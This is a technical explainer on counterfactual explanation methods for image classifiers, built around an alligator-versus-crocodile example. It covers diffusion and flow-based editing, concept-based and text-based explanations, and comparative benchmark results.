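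Better training can reduce entanglement but isn't guaranteed to remove it. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the separate factors behind a set of images can't be identified from the images alone. Changing few coordinates also doesn't guarantee a small visible edit. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) shows that a search in latent space can still change many parts of the input. One remedy is to copy only the narrowed snout into the original photograph, leaving the teeth unchanged, and run the classifier again.

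### The move to diffusion models

The images from these methods are no longer competitive. For edits to smiles in CelebA, *MaskDiME* (2026) lists an FID of 29.4 for DiVE and 10.2 for a later method called STEEX, and reports a still lower score for its own method, which uses a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) was early in applying them to this task. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute the rise of diffusion models to how well they capture what real images look like. The first diffusion-based explanations were slow to produce, though, because the classifier needs clean images to guide the edit, and obtaining one from a noisy image could take many steps.

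## Generating the changed image with diffusion and flow models

To make a counterfactual with a diffusion model, a program adds some noise to the alligator photograph and then steers the noise removal towards "crocodile". The noise hides details such as the outline of the snout, and the classifier can influence how the model fills them in again.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

Training starts with real photographs. For a photograph x, the noisy version at step t is

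x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and α_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A network learns to predict ε from x_t and the step number.

To generate a picture, the program starts at the last step, with pure noise, and works backwards:

1. The network predicts the noise in x_t.
2. A formula turns this prediction into a mean μ and a variance Σ, which describe the slightly cleaner images that could have come just before x_t.
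3. The program draws one of these images at random and repeats the process with it.

Because of the random draws, the same starting image can lead to different pictures.

The predicted noise, written ε̂, also gives a quick estimate of the finished picture:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

This estimate is much more accurate when little noise remains. For example, if pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the predicted noise for one pixel is wrong by 0.1, the estimated pixel is wrong by 0.075 when α_t is 0.64. When α_t is 0.04, it is wrong by 0.49, about a quarter of the whole range.

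### Steering the model with a classifier

A classifier can steer the process by shifting the mean at every step:

new mean = μ + Σ · ∇ log p(crocodile)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while the classifier pushes it towards the foil class.

This push is contrastive when alligator and crocodile are the two leading classes. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 87.6% for alligator, 11.8% for crocodile and 0.6% for lizard. The gradient of log p(crocodile) is then 0.882 times the gradient of the crocodile logit, minus 0.876 times the alligator logit's gradient, minus 0.006 times the lizard logit's gradient. This points in almost exactly the same direction as the gradient of the crocodile logit minus the alligator logit, so features the two classes share cancel out.

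The main difficulty is that the classifier learned from clean photographs, so its scores for the noisy image x_t, and the gradients of those scores, are unreliable. Training another classifier on noisy images would not help, because the counterfactual would then explain that classifier instead of the original.

Most methods therefore turn x_t into a clean picture before passing it to the classifier. The FiRe paper by Zeng and colleagues describes two usual ways of doing this. Running the remaining denoising steps gives a good picture but is slow, while using the one-step estimate x̂ is fast but less accurate.

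### DVCE and its cone

DVCE, short for diffusion visual counterfactual explanations, uses the one-step estimate. Augustin and colleagues designed it to explain any ImageNet classifier. For the alligator photograph, it works as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 100 of 200.
2. Calculate the estimate x̂ and pass it to the classifier.
3. Find the direction a in which x_t should change to raise the crocodile probability fastest, and the direction b that would most increase the L1 distance between x̂ and the original photograph.
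4. Scale a and b to length 1 and combine them: g = 0.1a − 0.15b.
5. Draw the next image from a normal distribution with variance Σ and this mean:

new mean = μ + Σ · ‖μ‖ · g

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains. It scales a and b to the same length because the size of raw gradients varies greatly from one photograph or classifier to another. With this scaling, the weights 0.1 and 0.15 worked across images and models. Blended Diffusion, an existing image editor that Augustin and colleagues adapted for comparison, needed new settings for each image.

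Starting halfway through the noising process keeps some trace of the original alligator, which pure noise would not, and gives the model more room to reshape the snout than a lightly noised photograph would. Augustin and colleagues compared starts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and judged halfway the best balance between staying close to the original and showing features of the new class.

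Even when an ordinary classifier receives the estimated clean picture, its gradient tends to produce tiny, meaningless changes, like those in an adversarial example. DVCE therefore also uses the gradient of an adversarially robust classifier, but keeps it within a cone around the gradient of the classifier being explained.

The cone contains every direction within 30° of the explained classifier's gradient. If the robust gradient already lies inside the cone, DVCE uses it unchanged. Otherwise, DVCE projects it onto the edge of the cone, in the direction

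u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · r ≈ 0.87v + 0.5r

Here v is the unit vector along the explained classifier's gradient, and r is the unit vector along the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to v. A small step along u still raises the explained classifier's crocodile probability, because u is only 30° from v.

The angle controls how much the robust classifier contributes. At 15° or less, the pictures often showed no features of the new class, while at 30° or more, they all showed some. The robust classifier may therefore be part of the reason the edit is readable.

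Twenty researchers in machine learning and related fields found meaningful features of the new class in 62.0% of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4% for Boreiko and colleagues' sparse method and 38.7% for Blended Diffusion. Blended Diffusion did best on realism, at 52.2% against 34.7% for DVCE, partly because it sometimes barely changed the photograph. When used to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, it left the siamang almost unchanged, and 80% of the judges called the result realistic.

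Because FID has the same weakness, Augustin and colleagues split the ImageNet classes into two sets, edited photographs from each set towards similar classes in the other, and compared the results with real photographs of the target classes. Unedited photographs scored 41.5, DVCE 17.6 and the sparse method 25.6. However, the sparse method stayed much closer to the originals, with an average L2 distance of 26 compared with 48 for DVCE. The study and these measurements used a robust classifier without the cone, so they do not measure how well the cone works.

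DVCE also revealed spurious cues. Edits towards "bee" added flowers instead of bees, since flowers often take up more of the training photographs than bees do. Edits towards "tench", a fish, added human faces and hands because many training photographs show an angler holding the fish.

### From DiME to region constraints

DiME, the method in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, is slower because it runs the remaining denoising steps to produce each clean picture. With its usual settings, it starts editing at step 60 of 200, so one counterfactual would take 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps if it ran every remaining step each time. The classifier can also influence the whole picture, so the reeds and water can change along with the snout.

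ACE, published in 2023, is a method for avoiding edits that look like noise. According to *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026), it runs an adversarial search but filters the classifier's gradients through a diffusion model's denoising process. This steers the search away from patterns that fool the classifier without changing anything meaningful. ACE then finds the regions that changed most and refines the edit there, which makes the edit sparser. But ACE is still slow and needs a lot of memory.

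FastDiME (2024) replaces DiME's repeated denoising with the one-step estimate, so computation grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. It also restricts edits to areas where the estimated clean image differs from the original. This mask is coarse, and a poor estimate can make unrelated areas differ too, which allows edits there.

Other methods reduced the computation by working on compressed images. LDCE uses latent diffusion, in which an autoencoder compresses the photograph before the diffusion model adds and removes noise. It also compares the explained classifier's gradient with the direction in which the diffusion model would change the image toward the foil class, and filters out patches where the two disagree. TIME uses Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, and learns text codes that steer the edit. It needs the classifier's predictions but not its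 gradients. However, it has to learn the text codes before it can edit a photograph, and its edits can spread over the whole picture.

RCSB (2025) uses a saliency method to choose a region and edits only inside it. This stops changes from spreading, but the region is fixed and cannot adapt during the edit. For example, if the region covers only the alligator's upper jaw, the method cannot expose the lower teeth, even if doing so would affect the classifier more.

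### Masks that move during the edit

*MaskDiME* chooses the region again at every denoising step. In its ImageNet experiments, it selects the 10% of pixels with the strongest influence on the foil class. On a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, that is the area of a square about 81 pixels wide. It then widens the selected areas slightly to avoid ragged patches.

The program uses this selection to make two masks. The larger mask determines where the noisy image can change, and everything outside it comes from a noised copy of the original photograph. The smaller mask covers half as many of the selected pixels and determines where the estimated clean picture can change. The rest of that picture keeps the original pixels, so the classifier receives mostly real photograph even when the one-step estimate is poor.

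Tests on smiles in CelebA faces show why the masks matter. DiME flipped the classifier's answer 97.2% of the time, with an FID of 3.17. Replacing its repeated denoising with one-step estimates cut the flip rate to 55.2% and raised FID to 95.76. Making the guidance eight times stronger brought the flip rate to 100%, but FID was still 15.94. Adding the moving masks lowered FID to 0.71 and kept the flip rate at 100%, while a fixed mask gave an FID of 4.21.

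MaskDiME selected regions less reliably on ImageNet because the gradients were noisy and inconsistent across each image. In a photograph of an alligator, it might select pixels scattered over the snout, skin and water.

FiRe keeps the noise level fixed as well. Zeng and colleagues point out that the usual process allows large changes early, when they are hard to confine to one area, and only small changes later, when it may be too late to reshape anything. FiRe mixes 60% of the photograph with 40% noise and edits that mixture up to 15 times. Each time, a separate network predicts the clean picture in one step, and the program uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the mixture. The program stops once the foil class reaches a probability of 85%.

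Once FiRe adds a region of the noisy mixture to its mask, that region stays editable, so a half-narrowed snout doesn't start to return to its old shape. A second mask, with soft edges, controls which changes appear in the clean picture.

To isolate the effect of the fixed noise level, Zeng and colleagues compared 15 edits at one level with 15 at falling levels, all without masks. On smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution collection of faces, the fixed level increased the flip rate from 90.3% to 95.2% and lowered FID from 31.49 to 19.13. In the full method, the flip rate fell to 87.3% with 20% noise. It was 99.9% with 60% noise, but FID rose from 1.98 to 8.14.

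Stopping early also improved the results. When the program kept editing after the foil class reached 85%, FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 and more facial attributes changed. However, FiRe needs its own clean-picture network for each dataset, and training each one took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics processors. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on faces and chest X-rays but not on ImageNet, so it is unclear how well it would handle whole animals in varied poses.

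### Flow models

The network that predicts FiRe's clean pictures belongs to a newer family of generators, called flow models. In the version most relevant here, the model learns to follow a straight line from noise to a picture:

z_t = t · z + (1 − t) · ε

A line runs from pure noise at t = 0 to the picture or its latent code, z, at t = 1. The network predicts the velocity v, the direction and speed of travel along this line. To generate a picture, the program takes small steps in the direction of v. It makes no random draws after the initial noise, which Zeid and Bender argue makes a gradient search more stable.

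LeapFactual, a 2025 method, applies this kind of model to counterfactuals without depending on a particular type of classifier. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, group it with TIME among methods that do not need the classifier's gradients. They consider these methods fast but criticise them for generally lacking a way to keep edits small or produce several distinct ones.

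SCE-LITE-HQ can do both using Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-based image generator, without further training. While it edits the compressed photograph, it restores areas that have barely changed. If the user asks for a second counterfactual, it prevents changes to the regions that the first one altered. For the alligator, the first edit might narrow the snout, and the second would have to change another part of the image, perhaps the reeds.

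Zeid and Bender handle noisy gradients differently from DVCE. They train a copy of the classifier to give the same answers but respond more smoothly to small changes, and use the copy's gradients to guide the edit. On a classifier for blond hair, using the copy instead of the original raised the flip rate from 28% to 72%. To exclude adversarial edits, they measured this flip rate with a smoothed classifier. That classifier was trained in much the same way as the copy, so the test may favour edits that the copy guided.

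SCE-LITE-HQ also works on photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At this size, it showed that a hair-colour classifier also responded to blue eyes, which often go with blond hair. FastDiME did not show this at a lower resolution, and at that resolution it might also miss a crocodile's teeth.

### When the classifier pushes against the flow

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of working with compressed images. It starts from a mixture of 60% compressed photograph and 40% noise, and moves it towards a clean picture in 20 steps. At each step, the flow model predicts a velocity v, and the classifier adds a push u towards the foil class. These can partly oppose each other, for example when v moves the image back towards a natural alligator while u moves it towards a crocodile.

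Adding the full push can lead to excessive edits, but removing everything that opposes the flow can leave the alligator an alligator. CLEAR splits the push into a part along the line of the flow, u∥, and a part at right angles to it, u⊥. It then weakens only the opposing part:

û = u⊥ + (1 − β) · u∥

β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The cosine is negative when the push opposes the flow. If it is −0.1, β is 0.2 and CLEAR keeps 80% of the opposing part. If it is −0.4, CLEAR keeps only 20%, and at −0.5 or below it removes all of the opposing part. When the cosine is positive, β is zero and CLEAR keeps the whole push. CLEAR then limits the length of the adjusted push so that it cannot overwhelm the flow.

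In tests on faces and ImageNet animals, CLEAR kept 83.3% to 88.8% of the opposing part on average, depending on the task, so most conflicts were mild. Conflicts became more frequent but weaker towards the end of generation. The strongest ones came early on the ImageNet pairs and around the middle on faces.

With this modest correction, CLEAR reached an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6% for smiles in CelebA-HQ. Keeping the whole push raised FID to 4.47, and removing all opposition gave an FID of 3.66 and a flip rate of 95.6%.

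The other weakness is that an autoencoder loses detail when it rebuilds the photograph. ECED, an earlier latent method, adjusts its decoder for each photograph to avoid this, which takes extra time. CLEAR copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region, so the reeds stay exactly as they were if the program has placed the region correctly.

To choose the region, CLEAR runs Grad-CAM for the foil class, takes the most influential pixels (the top 30% on ImageNet) and keeps the largest connected patch. This could hide a second cause. If the classifier responds to both the snout and a separate stretch of riverbank, CLEAR keeps only the larger patch at each step.

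### Editing without gradients

Bender and Morik avoid the problem of noisy gradients altogether. Their method, DiDAE, describes a photograph by the list of numbers that a large pretrained image model produces for it, changes that list in one step, and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a picture. To explain a particular classifier, it first trains a simple linear formula to imitate the classifier's score. If z is the list of numbers and w the weights of the formula, the score is w·z. The method then moves z along one chosen direction, v_k, by

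δ = −2 (w·z) / (w·v_k) · v_k

This reverses the sign of the score while keeping its size, and each direction gives a separate counterfactual.

Reversing the score can require much more change than is needed to reach the decision boundary. The earlier classifier with two features gave the alligator photograph a score of 1.2, with weights of 4 for snout breadth and 2 for swamp. Reversing this to −1.2 by changing only the snout would require reducing its breadth from 0.8 to 0.2, although 0.5 would already reach the boundary. Changing only the background would require a swamp share of −0.5, which no photograph can have.

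On synthetic pictures of squares, Bender and Morik measured about 64 counterfactuals per second for DiDAE, compared with 3 for FastDiME and 0.02 for DiME and ACE. But DiDAE's flip rate after excluding adversarial edits was only 17.5%, while the best competing method reached 36.0%.

### Comparing the 2026 results

The most relevant benchmark for alligators and crocodiles uses pairs of ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 classifier. The table combines results from Zeng and colleagues' paper on CLEAR for the cougar and cheetah pair and the sorrel (a chestnut horse) and zebra pair. Similarity compares the query image with the counterfactual using features from a separate network, and its maximum is 1. The last three columns cover only cougar and cheetah.

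| Method | Flip rate, sorrel–zebra | Flip rate, cougar–cheetah | Similarity | FID | COUT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DiME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.11 | 268.2 | −0.16 |
| FastDiME | 14.0% | 18.0% | 0.12 | 133.0 | −0.11 |
| ACE, L1 version | 47.0% | 77.0% | 0.91 | 70.2 | 0.02 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 99.0% | 0.70 | 46.9 | 0.49 |
| LDCE, guided by classifier | 88.0% | 100.0% | 0.62 | 71.0 | 0.51 |
| RCSB | 94.7% | 100.0% | 0.92 | **17.2** | **0.92** |
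| MaskDiME | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.93 | 37.4 | **0.92** |
| CLEAR | **99.9%** | 100.0% | **0.96** | 21.6 | 0.84 |

Several methods flip the classifier's label for almost every cougar or cheetah image, so the flip rate no longer distinguishes them. CLEAR's images stay closest to the original photographs, while RCSB's are the most realistic. RCSB and MaskDiME also score better than CLEAR on COUT, the counterfactual-transition score.

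The figures within each column are broadly comparable because the papers follow the same protocol, but they come from different research groups. *MaskDiME* notes that the figures for DiME, FastDiME and DVCE come from the RCSB paper, not from the groups that developed the methods. DiME and FastDiME may have done very poorly partly because their settings didn't suit ImageNet, since both methods had worked on faces.

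The FID values cannot be compared with those from other tests. DVCE scores 46.9 here but scored 17.6 in Augustin and colleagues' own evaluation, which used different classes, a robust classifier and another way of selecting the real photographs.

The next table covers smiles in CelebA-HQ, with a DenseNet-121 classifier and photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Face similarity is measured with a face-recognition network, and "attributes changed" is the average number of facial attributes altered per edit.

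| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DiME | 97.0% | 0.67 | 2.63 | 18.1 |
| TIME | 97.1% | 0.79 | 2.97 | 10.98 |
| ACE, L1 version | 95.0% | 0.89 | 1.56 | 3.21 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 0.93 | **1.22** | 3.04 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | **0.94** | 1.41 | 2.51 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | **0.94** | 1.30 | 2.18 |
| FiRe | **99.9%** | 0.93 | **1.22** | **1.98** |

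The differences between the three newest methods are small. A stricter version of FID compares the counterfactuals with a different half of the dataset, which reduces the advantage of methods that copy original pixels back. On that version, CLEAR scored 17.4 and FiRe 17.9, the reverse of their order on standard FID.

The reported run times do not show whether FiRe or CLEAR is faster, because the two methods were tested separately, with different image sizes and batch sizes. On photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58.1 times as fast as DiME. On photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, FiRe was about three times as fast as MaskDiME and made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes.

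SCE-LITE-HQ doesn't fit into either table. Zeid and Bender used a ResNet-18 classifier and their own measures of success.

### A run on the alligator photograph

For alligators and crocodiles, the edited picture should keep the animal's pose and size, the camera angle and the light. It should also keep the reeds, unless they affect the classifier's answer. A researcher who lets the program edit only the snout will not learn whether changing the riverbank would also have changed the classifier's answer, so she should do another run in which the program can edit the whole picture.

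As with region swapping, a photograph from above suits changes to the snout, and one in profile suits changes to the teeth. Narrowing the snout uncovers a strip of background that the generator must fill in, so the mask needs to extend a little beyond the snout.

The researcher also needs to test the amount of noise. Too little leaves the snout's outline unchanged, and too much may produce a different animal on a different bank. The researcher can increase the noise gradually and use the lowest level at which the classifier predicts "crocodile" and the change is visible.

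She also needs a control run with the same starting photograph and noise but no guidance from the classifier. If the snout narrows there too, the diffusion model made that change without the classifier. Repeating both runs with different noise would show which changes depend on chance. Suppose the snout narrows in nine of ten guided runs and no control runs, while sand appears equally often in both. The narrower snout is then a better candidate than the sand for what the classifier responds to, and she can test it by pasting only the narrow snout into the original photograph.

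## Putting the difference into words

A counterfactual picture leaves the user to find the change and name it. Someone comparing the alligator photograph with its edited copy may notice the narrower snout, or the strip of riverbank that the generator filled in beside it. The sentence "the snout is rounded, not pointed" specifies the difference, but a method has to choose those words. Some methods choose words that fit the animals and the photograph, while others look for features that change the classifier's scores.

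### Finding a crocodile phrase that doesn't fit

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, built a system that explains why a bird does not belong to a named species. For example, a bird is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings. For the alligator photograph, the system would work like this:

1. A text generator describes photographs of the foil class, here crocodiles. It has learned to mention features that distinguish one class from another.
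2. A program extracts phrases from these descriptions, such as "narrow snout" and "visible lower teeth".
3. A second model scores how well each phrase fits the alligator photograph.
4. The program takes the phrase that fits worst and puts it into a negative sentence, such as "This is not a crocodile because it does not have a narrow snout."

The system starts from descriptions of crocodiles because datasets rarely record what a photograph lacks. With 200 bird species, each photograph would need 199 explanations, one for every species it doesn't show.

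The most accurate model for step 3 was the phrase critic. It builds on an existing model that finds the region of a photograph best matching a phrase and scores the match. As Hendricks, Hu and colleagues explain in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), these raw scores are hard to compare. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The critic uses the phrases, their regions and the raw scores to produce a score that can be compared across body parts and photographs.

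To train the critic, the researchers needed false descriptions as well as true ones. They made ten false sentences for each photograph by swapping attributes, for instance changing "red head" to "black head". For each pair of sentences, training minimises

max(0, S(false) − S(true) + 1)

Here S is the critic's score. The loss reaches zero once the true sentence scores at least 1 higher than the false one.

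Swapping works well for colours, since a red eye cannot also be black. It works less well for snout width, because a medium-width snout might fit both "broad" and "narrow".

Hendricks and colleagues tested the system by checking how often people's descriptions of a photograph included a phrase for a feature supposedly missing from it. This happened 7.4% of the time with the phrase critic and 16.3% of the time when the program picked a candidate phrase at random. The true error rates may be higher, because people do not mention everything they see.

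The critic also makes visual mistakes, such as accepting "red beak" for a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit. A low score can be ambiguous too. If the alligator's snout is under water, "narrow snout" may score badly because the critic cannot detect a snout at all, and the photograph would not support the resulting sentence.

A more basic limit is that the critic compares phrases with the photograph, not with the classifier's behaviour. Hendricks and colleagues state that their text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. In one of their examples, the system explains that a Crested Auklet is not a Red Faced Cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. Goyal and colleagues' region swapping also picked out the beak for the same two seabirds, but only the swap changed what the classifier received. The text system would produce the same sentence for a classifier that told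 the two birds apart by the sea behind them.

Hendricks and colleagues also suggest saying that if this bird had been a cormorant, it would have had a long flat bill. This wording goes from the species to a feature, but a counterfactual explanation of a classifier has to start from the feature and show how the label would change.

The invented numbers below show how the two can come apart. Alligator's lead over crocodile is again 2.

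| Change to the photograph | Critic's score for the crocodile phrase | Fall in alligator's lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Narrow the snout | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Expose the lower teeth | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Replace the reeds with sand | not considered | 0.8 |

The critic gives "visible lower teeth" the lowest score, so the sentence would be about teeth. It would be true of the photograph and typical of the animals, but exposing the teeth affects this classifier least. Sand would not be a candidate if the system had learned only from descriptions of the animals.

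### The smallest set of concepts

*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) searches for the smallest set of concepts that, when added to the image or deleted from it, would make the classifier give a named alternative. A concept might be a zebra's stripes or a dog's pointed ears. It calls the selected concepts fault-lines, a term from cognitive psychology for the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative.

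In the table, no single change removes alligator's lead of 2. Narrowing the snout and exposing the teeth lowers it by 1.9, which leaves alligator just ahead. Narrowing the snout and replacing the reeds with sand lowers it by 2.3, so this is the smallest set of changes that switches the label. The explanation would be "With a narrower snout and a sandy bank, the classifier would have labelled it a crocodile." The shorter answer, "rounded, not pointed", includes the larger influence but leaves out a necessary change.

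This calculation assumes that the effects add up, but in a real network they may not. The search also slows as the list of concepts grows. A list of 168 concepts contains 14,028 pairs and about 776,000 groups of three. In *Meaningfully Explaining Model Mistakes Using Conceptual Counterfactuals*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) reimplemented CoCoX to compare it with their own method, and replaced the yes-or-no choice for each concept with a continuous amount. This makes the problem easier to solve but no longer guarantees the smallest set.

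A researcher can partly check the result by undoing each change in turn. If the label stays "crocodile" after she restores the reeds, the sand was unnecessary. Even if every change proves necessary, a smaller set made of other concepts might also change the label.

### The zebra labelled "African crocodile"

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou show a photograph of a zebra that a classifier labels "African crocodile" with a probability of 78%. Their method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), gives the concept "field" a score of 0.43 and "water" a score of −0.79.

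The scores refer to the correct class, "zebra". Adding "field" or removing "water" would raise the probability of "zebra". A reader who assumes the scores refer to "crocodile" would conclude that water counted against "crocodile", when it helped keep the classifier from answering "zebra".

To calculate the scores, CCE first learns how the image classifier represents each concept. Abid and colleagues chose 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. For each one, they usually collected 100 photographs that showed the concept and 100 that did not. They passed these through the image classifier and recorded the numbers in its second-to-last layer, then trained a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary, and moving a photograph's numbers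 in this direction adds more of the concept. They dropped two concepts that the linear classifiers could not recognise reliably.

CCE then looks for the amounts w of all the concepts that minimise

L(zebra, t(b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

Here b(x) is the list of numbers for the photograph x, t is the rest of the classifier, and cᵢ is the vector for concept i. The loss L falls as the probability of "zebra" rises. The other two terms favour few, small changes, as in Dhurandhar and colleagues' formula.

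Each vector is scaled so that w = 1 is the largest amount of that concept in the example photographs. The score of −0.79 for water therefore means removing 79% of that amount. It doesn't mean that the probability of "zebra" would change by 79 percentage points.

CCE also limits each amount, so it cannot add a concept that the photograph already contains or remove one that is absent. With the paper's usual settings, the sign of a score therefore shows whether the method detected the concept. A negative score for "water" means that it detected water in the photograph, and a positive score for "field" means that it detected no field. If it detects stripes and they favour "zebra", their score is zero, because CCE cannot add more and removing them would not help. The explanation therefore lists only the concepts whose presence or absence counted against the correct answer.

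The explanation also depends on the foil. Water helps explain why this classifier predicted "African crocodile" rather than "zebra", but it may not explain why it would predict "African crocodile" rather than "American alligator", because photographs of both reptiles often contain water. To find out, a researcher would have to run CCE again with "American alligator" as the desired class.

### Checking the named concept

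To find out whether CCE identifies the right concepts, Abid and colleagues trained 20 animal classifiers with known faults. In one, every training photograph of a dog contained snow. The classifier labelled 76% of dogs in snow correctly, but only 12% of dogs without it. CCE should identify the missing snow as the reason for the errors on dogs without snow.

Across the 20 classifiers, CCE ranked the known spurious cue among its top three concepts for 95% of the misclassified photographs, compared with 73% for the reimplemented version of CoCoX and 2% for three concepts chosen at random. On a classifier without these deliberate faults, CCE returned the same cues only 4% of the time, so it was not simply returning whatever the photographs lacked.

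A high rank doesn't show that the classifier relies heavily on a concept, though. The classifier trained on elephants beside buildings correctly labelled 82% of elephants pictured with a building and 72% of those without one, a much smaller gap than for snow. CCE still ranked "building" among its top three concepts for every error it explained.

CCE can only use concepts on its list. When Abid and colleagues removed "snow" from the list, the top five concepts for the same fault were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. "Mountain" is a clue to the answer, but "minibike" and "headlight" would probably mislead an engineer. For the alligator photograph, someone would have to add "narrow snout" to the list. Without it, CCE might return "muzzle", or a concept such as "water" whose vector happens to point in a useful direction.

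The researchers saw this happen with photographs of skin conditions, where CCE sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan". They think the vectors for these concepts resembled skin textures missing from the list. The same could be true of "water" in the zebra photograph. The simplest check would be to edit the water out and run the classifier again.

In one experiment, Abid and colleagues gradually turned photographs of green Granny Smith apples grey. As the classifier became less likely to recognise the apples, the score for adding "greenness" rose. This is good evidence for a simple colour change, but snout shape is harder to isolate.

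### Taking the concepts from text

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, object that concept vectors depend too much on the photographs used to learn them. They learned a vector for "stripe" twice, using a different random set of 30 photographs each time, and the cosine between the two vectors was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same direction. Differences like this were common across CCE's 170 concepts, and explanations made with the two sets ranked the concepts very differently. The test is somewhat harsh on CCE, which normally used 100 photographs for each group.

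Concepts can also become entangled. Photographs chosen to show "green" often contain grass, and photographs of grass are usually green. When Kim and colleagues used CCE to explain why a picture of a green apple was not classified as a strawberry, it gave a large negative score to "grass", although the picture contained no grass.

This would be a serious problem for snouts. If most of the example photographs for "narrow snout" show crocodiles, the vector will also encode crocodile teeth, colouring and riverbanks. Adding it would raise the crocodile score even if the classifier had learned nothing about snout shape. Photographs of mugger crocodiles would be useful negative examples because these crocodiles have broad snouts.

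Kim and colleagues' method, CounTEX, needs no example photographs of a concept. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers in the same space, so that a photograph lies close to a sentence describing it. CounTEX takes a neutral sentence and one that mentions the concept, and subtracts one list from the other:

v(stripes) = CLIP("a photo of striped object") − CLIP("a photo of object")

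The result is a direction that should add stripes. A user who wants to test a new concept only has to type it.

CLIP's numbers do not match those inside the classifier, so CounTEX trains two small networks to translate between them. The full path is

x → classifier's numbers → CLIP's numbers → add concepts → classifier's numbers → scores

As in CCE, the computer adjusts the amounts of the concepts until the classifier's answer changes to the desired class, keeping the change small and the list of concepts short. If the user asks about a correct answer, the desired class can be any foil. So the alligator photograph could be the input, with "African crocodile" as the desired class and phrases about snouts, teeth and riverbanks as the concepts.

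The translation loses some information. For ResNet-18, the error when translating into CLIP's space was 0.25 on the paper's scale, while two photographs of the same class differed by 0.68 on average. In the other direction, the error was 0.33 and the average difference was 0.71. These errors may be acceptable for a background or a coat pattern, but the difference between two similar snouts could be small enough to be lost in the error.

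Directions derived from text can also be entangled. If CLIP learned the phrase "narrow snout" mainly from captions of crocodiles, the direction may include much more than the snout. Kim and colleagues expect CLIP's very large training set to reduce this risk, and in the apple example their method correctly named "green". They also found that rewording the sentences that mention the concepts barely changed the explanations, although this doesn't rule out a direction that consistently represents the wrong thing.

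### The hippopotamus and the animal attributes

Kim and colleagues tested one explanation on a photograph of a hippopotamus that a classifier had labelled "rhinoceros". Their explanation method, CounTEX, indicated that adding "water" and removing "field" would help most to correct the label. When the researchers replaced the background with water and left the animal unchanged, the classifier changed its answer to "hippopotamus". They then found that most training photographs of rhinoceroses showed fields, while water was common in those of hippopotamuses.

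The edit supports the explanation for that photograph. Because it added water and removed the field at the same time, it cannot show whether either change alone would have been enough. The classifier also used CLIP's own numbers, so this case did not test the two translation networks.

The larger comparison with CCE used two collections of animal photographs that list the attributes of each class. For example, if the photograph showed a polar bear and the foil was "zebra", a good explanation should rank attributes found only in zebras at the top and those found only in polar bears at the bottom. The score is the probability that a random attribute of the first kind ranks above a random one of the second, so guessing gives 0.5. On the collection of 50 kinds of animal, with ResNet-18 as the classifier, CounTEX scored 0.73 and CCE scored 0.61. CounTEX also did better in the other five comparisons.

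Kim and colleagues treat this as a measure of accuracy, but it measures agreement with facts about the animals, not with what the classifier uses. The same is true of the test of SCOUT on bird parts. The hippopotamus edit is better evidence of faithfulness, though it covers only one photograph.

### When the difference is a relation

A list of concepts can miss how the parts of an animal fit together. Alligators and crocodiles differ in how their lower teeth fit against the upper jaw, but the set {lower teeth, upper jaw} describes either animal because both have these parts.

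A graph can record this. Each part is a node, and a labelled line between two nodes gives their relation:

- alligator: lower teeth — inside — upper jaw
- crocodile: lower teeth — outside — upper jaw

Changing one label turns the first graph into the second. Each addition, deletion or replacement has a weight, and graph edit distance is the lowest total weight of the edits needed to turn one graph into another. The weights can reflect meaning if they are based on a hierarchy of concepts. Reeds and grass are both plants, so replacing "reeds" with "grass" can have a lower weight than replacing it with "car".

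*U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off. Sets are fast to compare but lose the relations. Full graphs keep them, but comparing graphs requires the graph edit distance, which is NP-hard, so no known method can always find the exact answer quickly as the graphs grow. U-CECE lets users choose from several levels of detail to suit their data and computing power. A set is probably enough for an explanation about snout width, but one about the teeth needs the relation.

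Even a graph depends on its labels. If the program that describes the photograph records only "teeth" and "jaw", the graph omits the difference between the two animals, and the search cannot find it.

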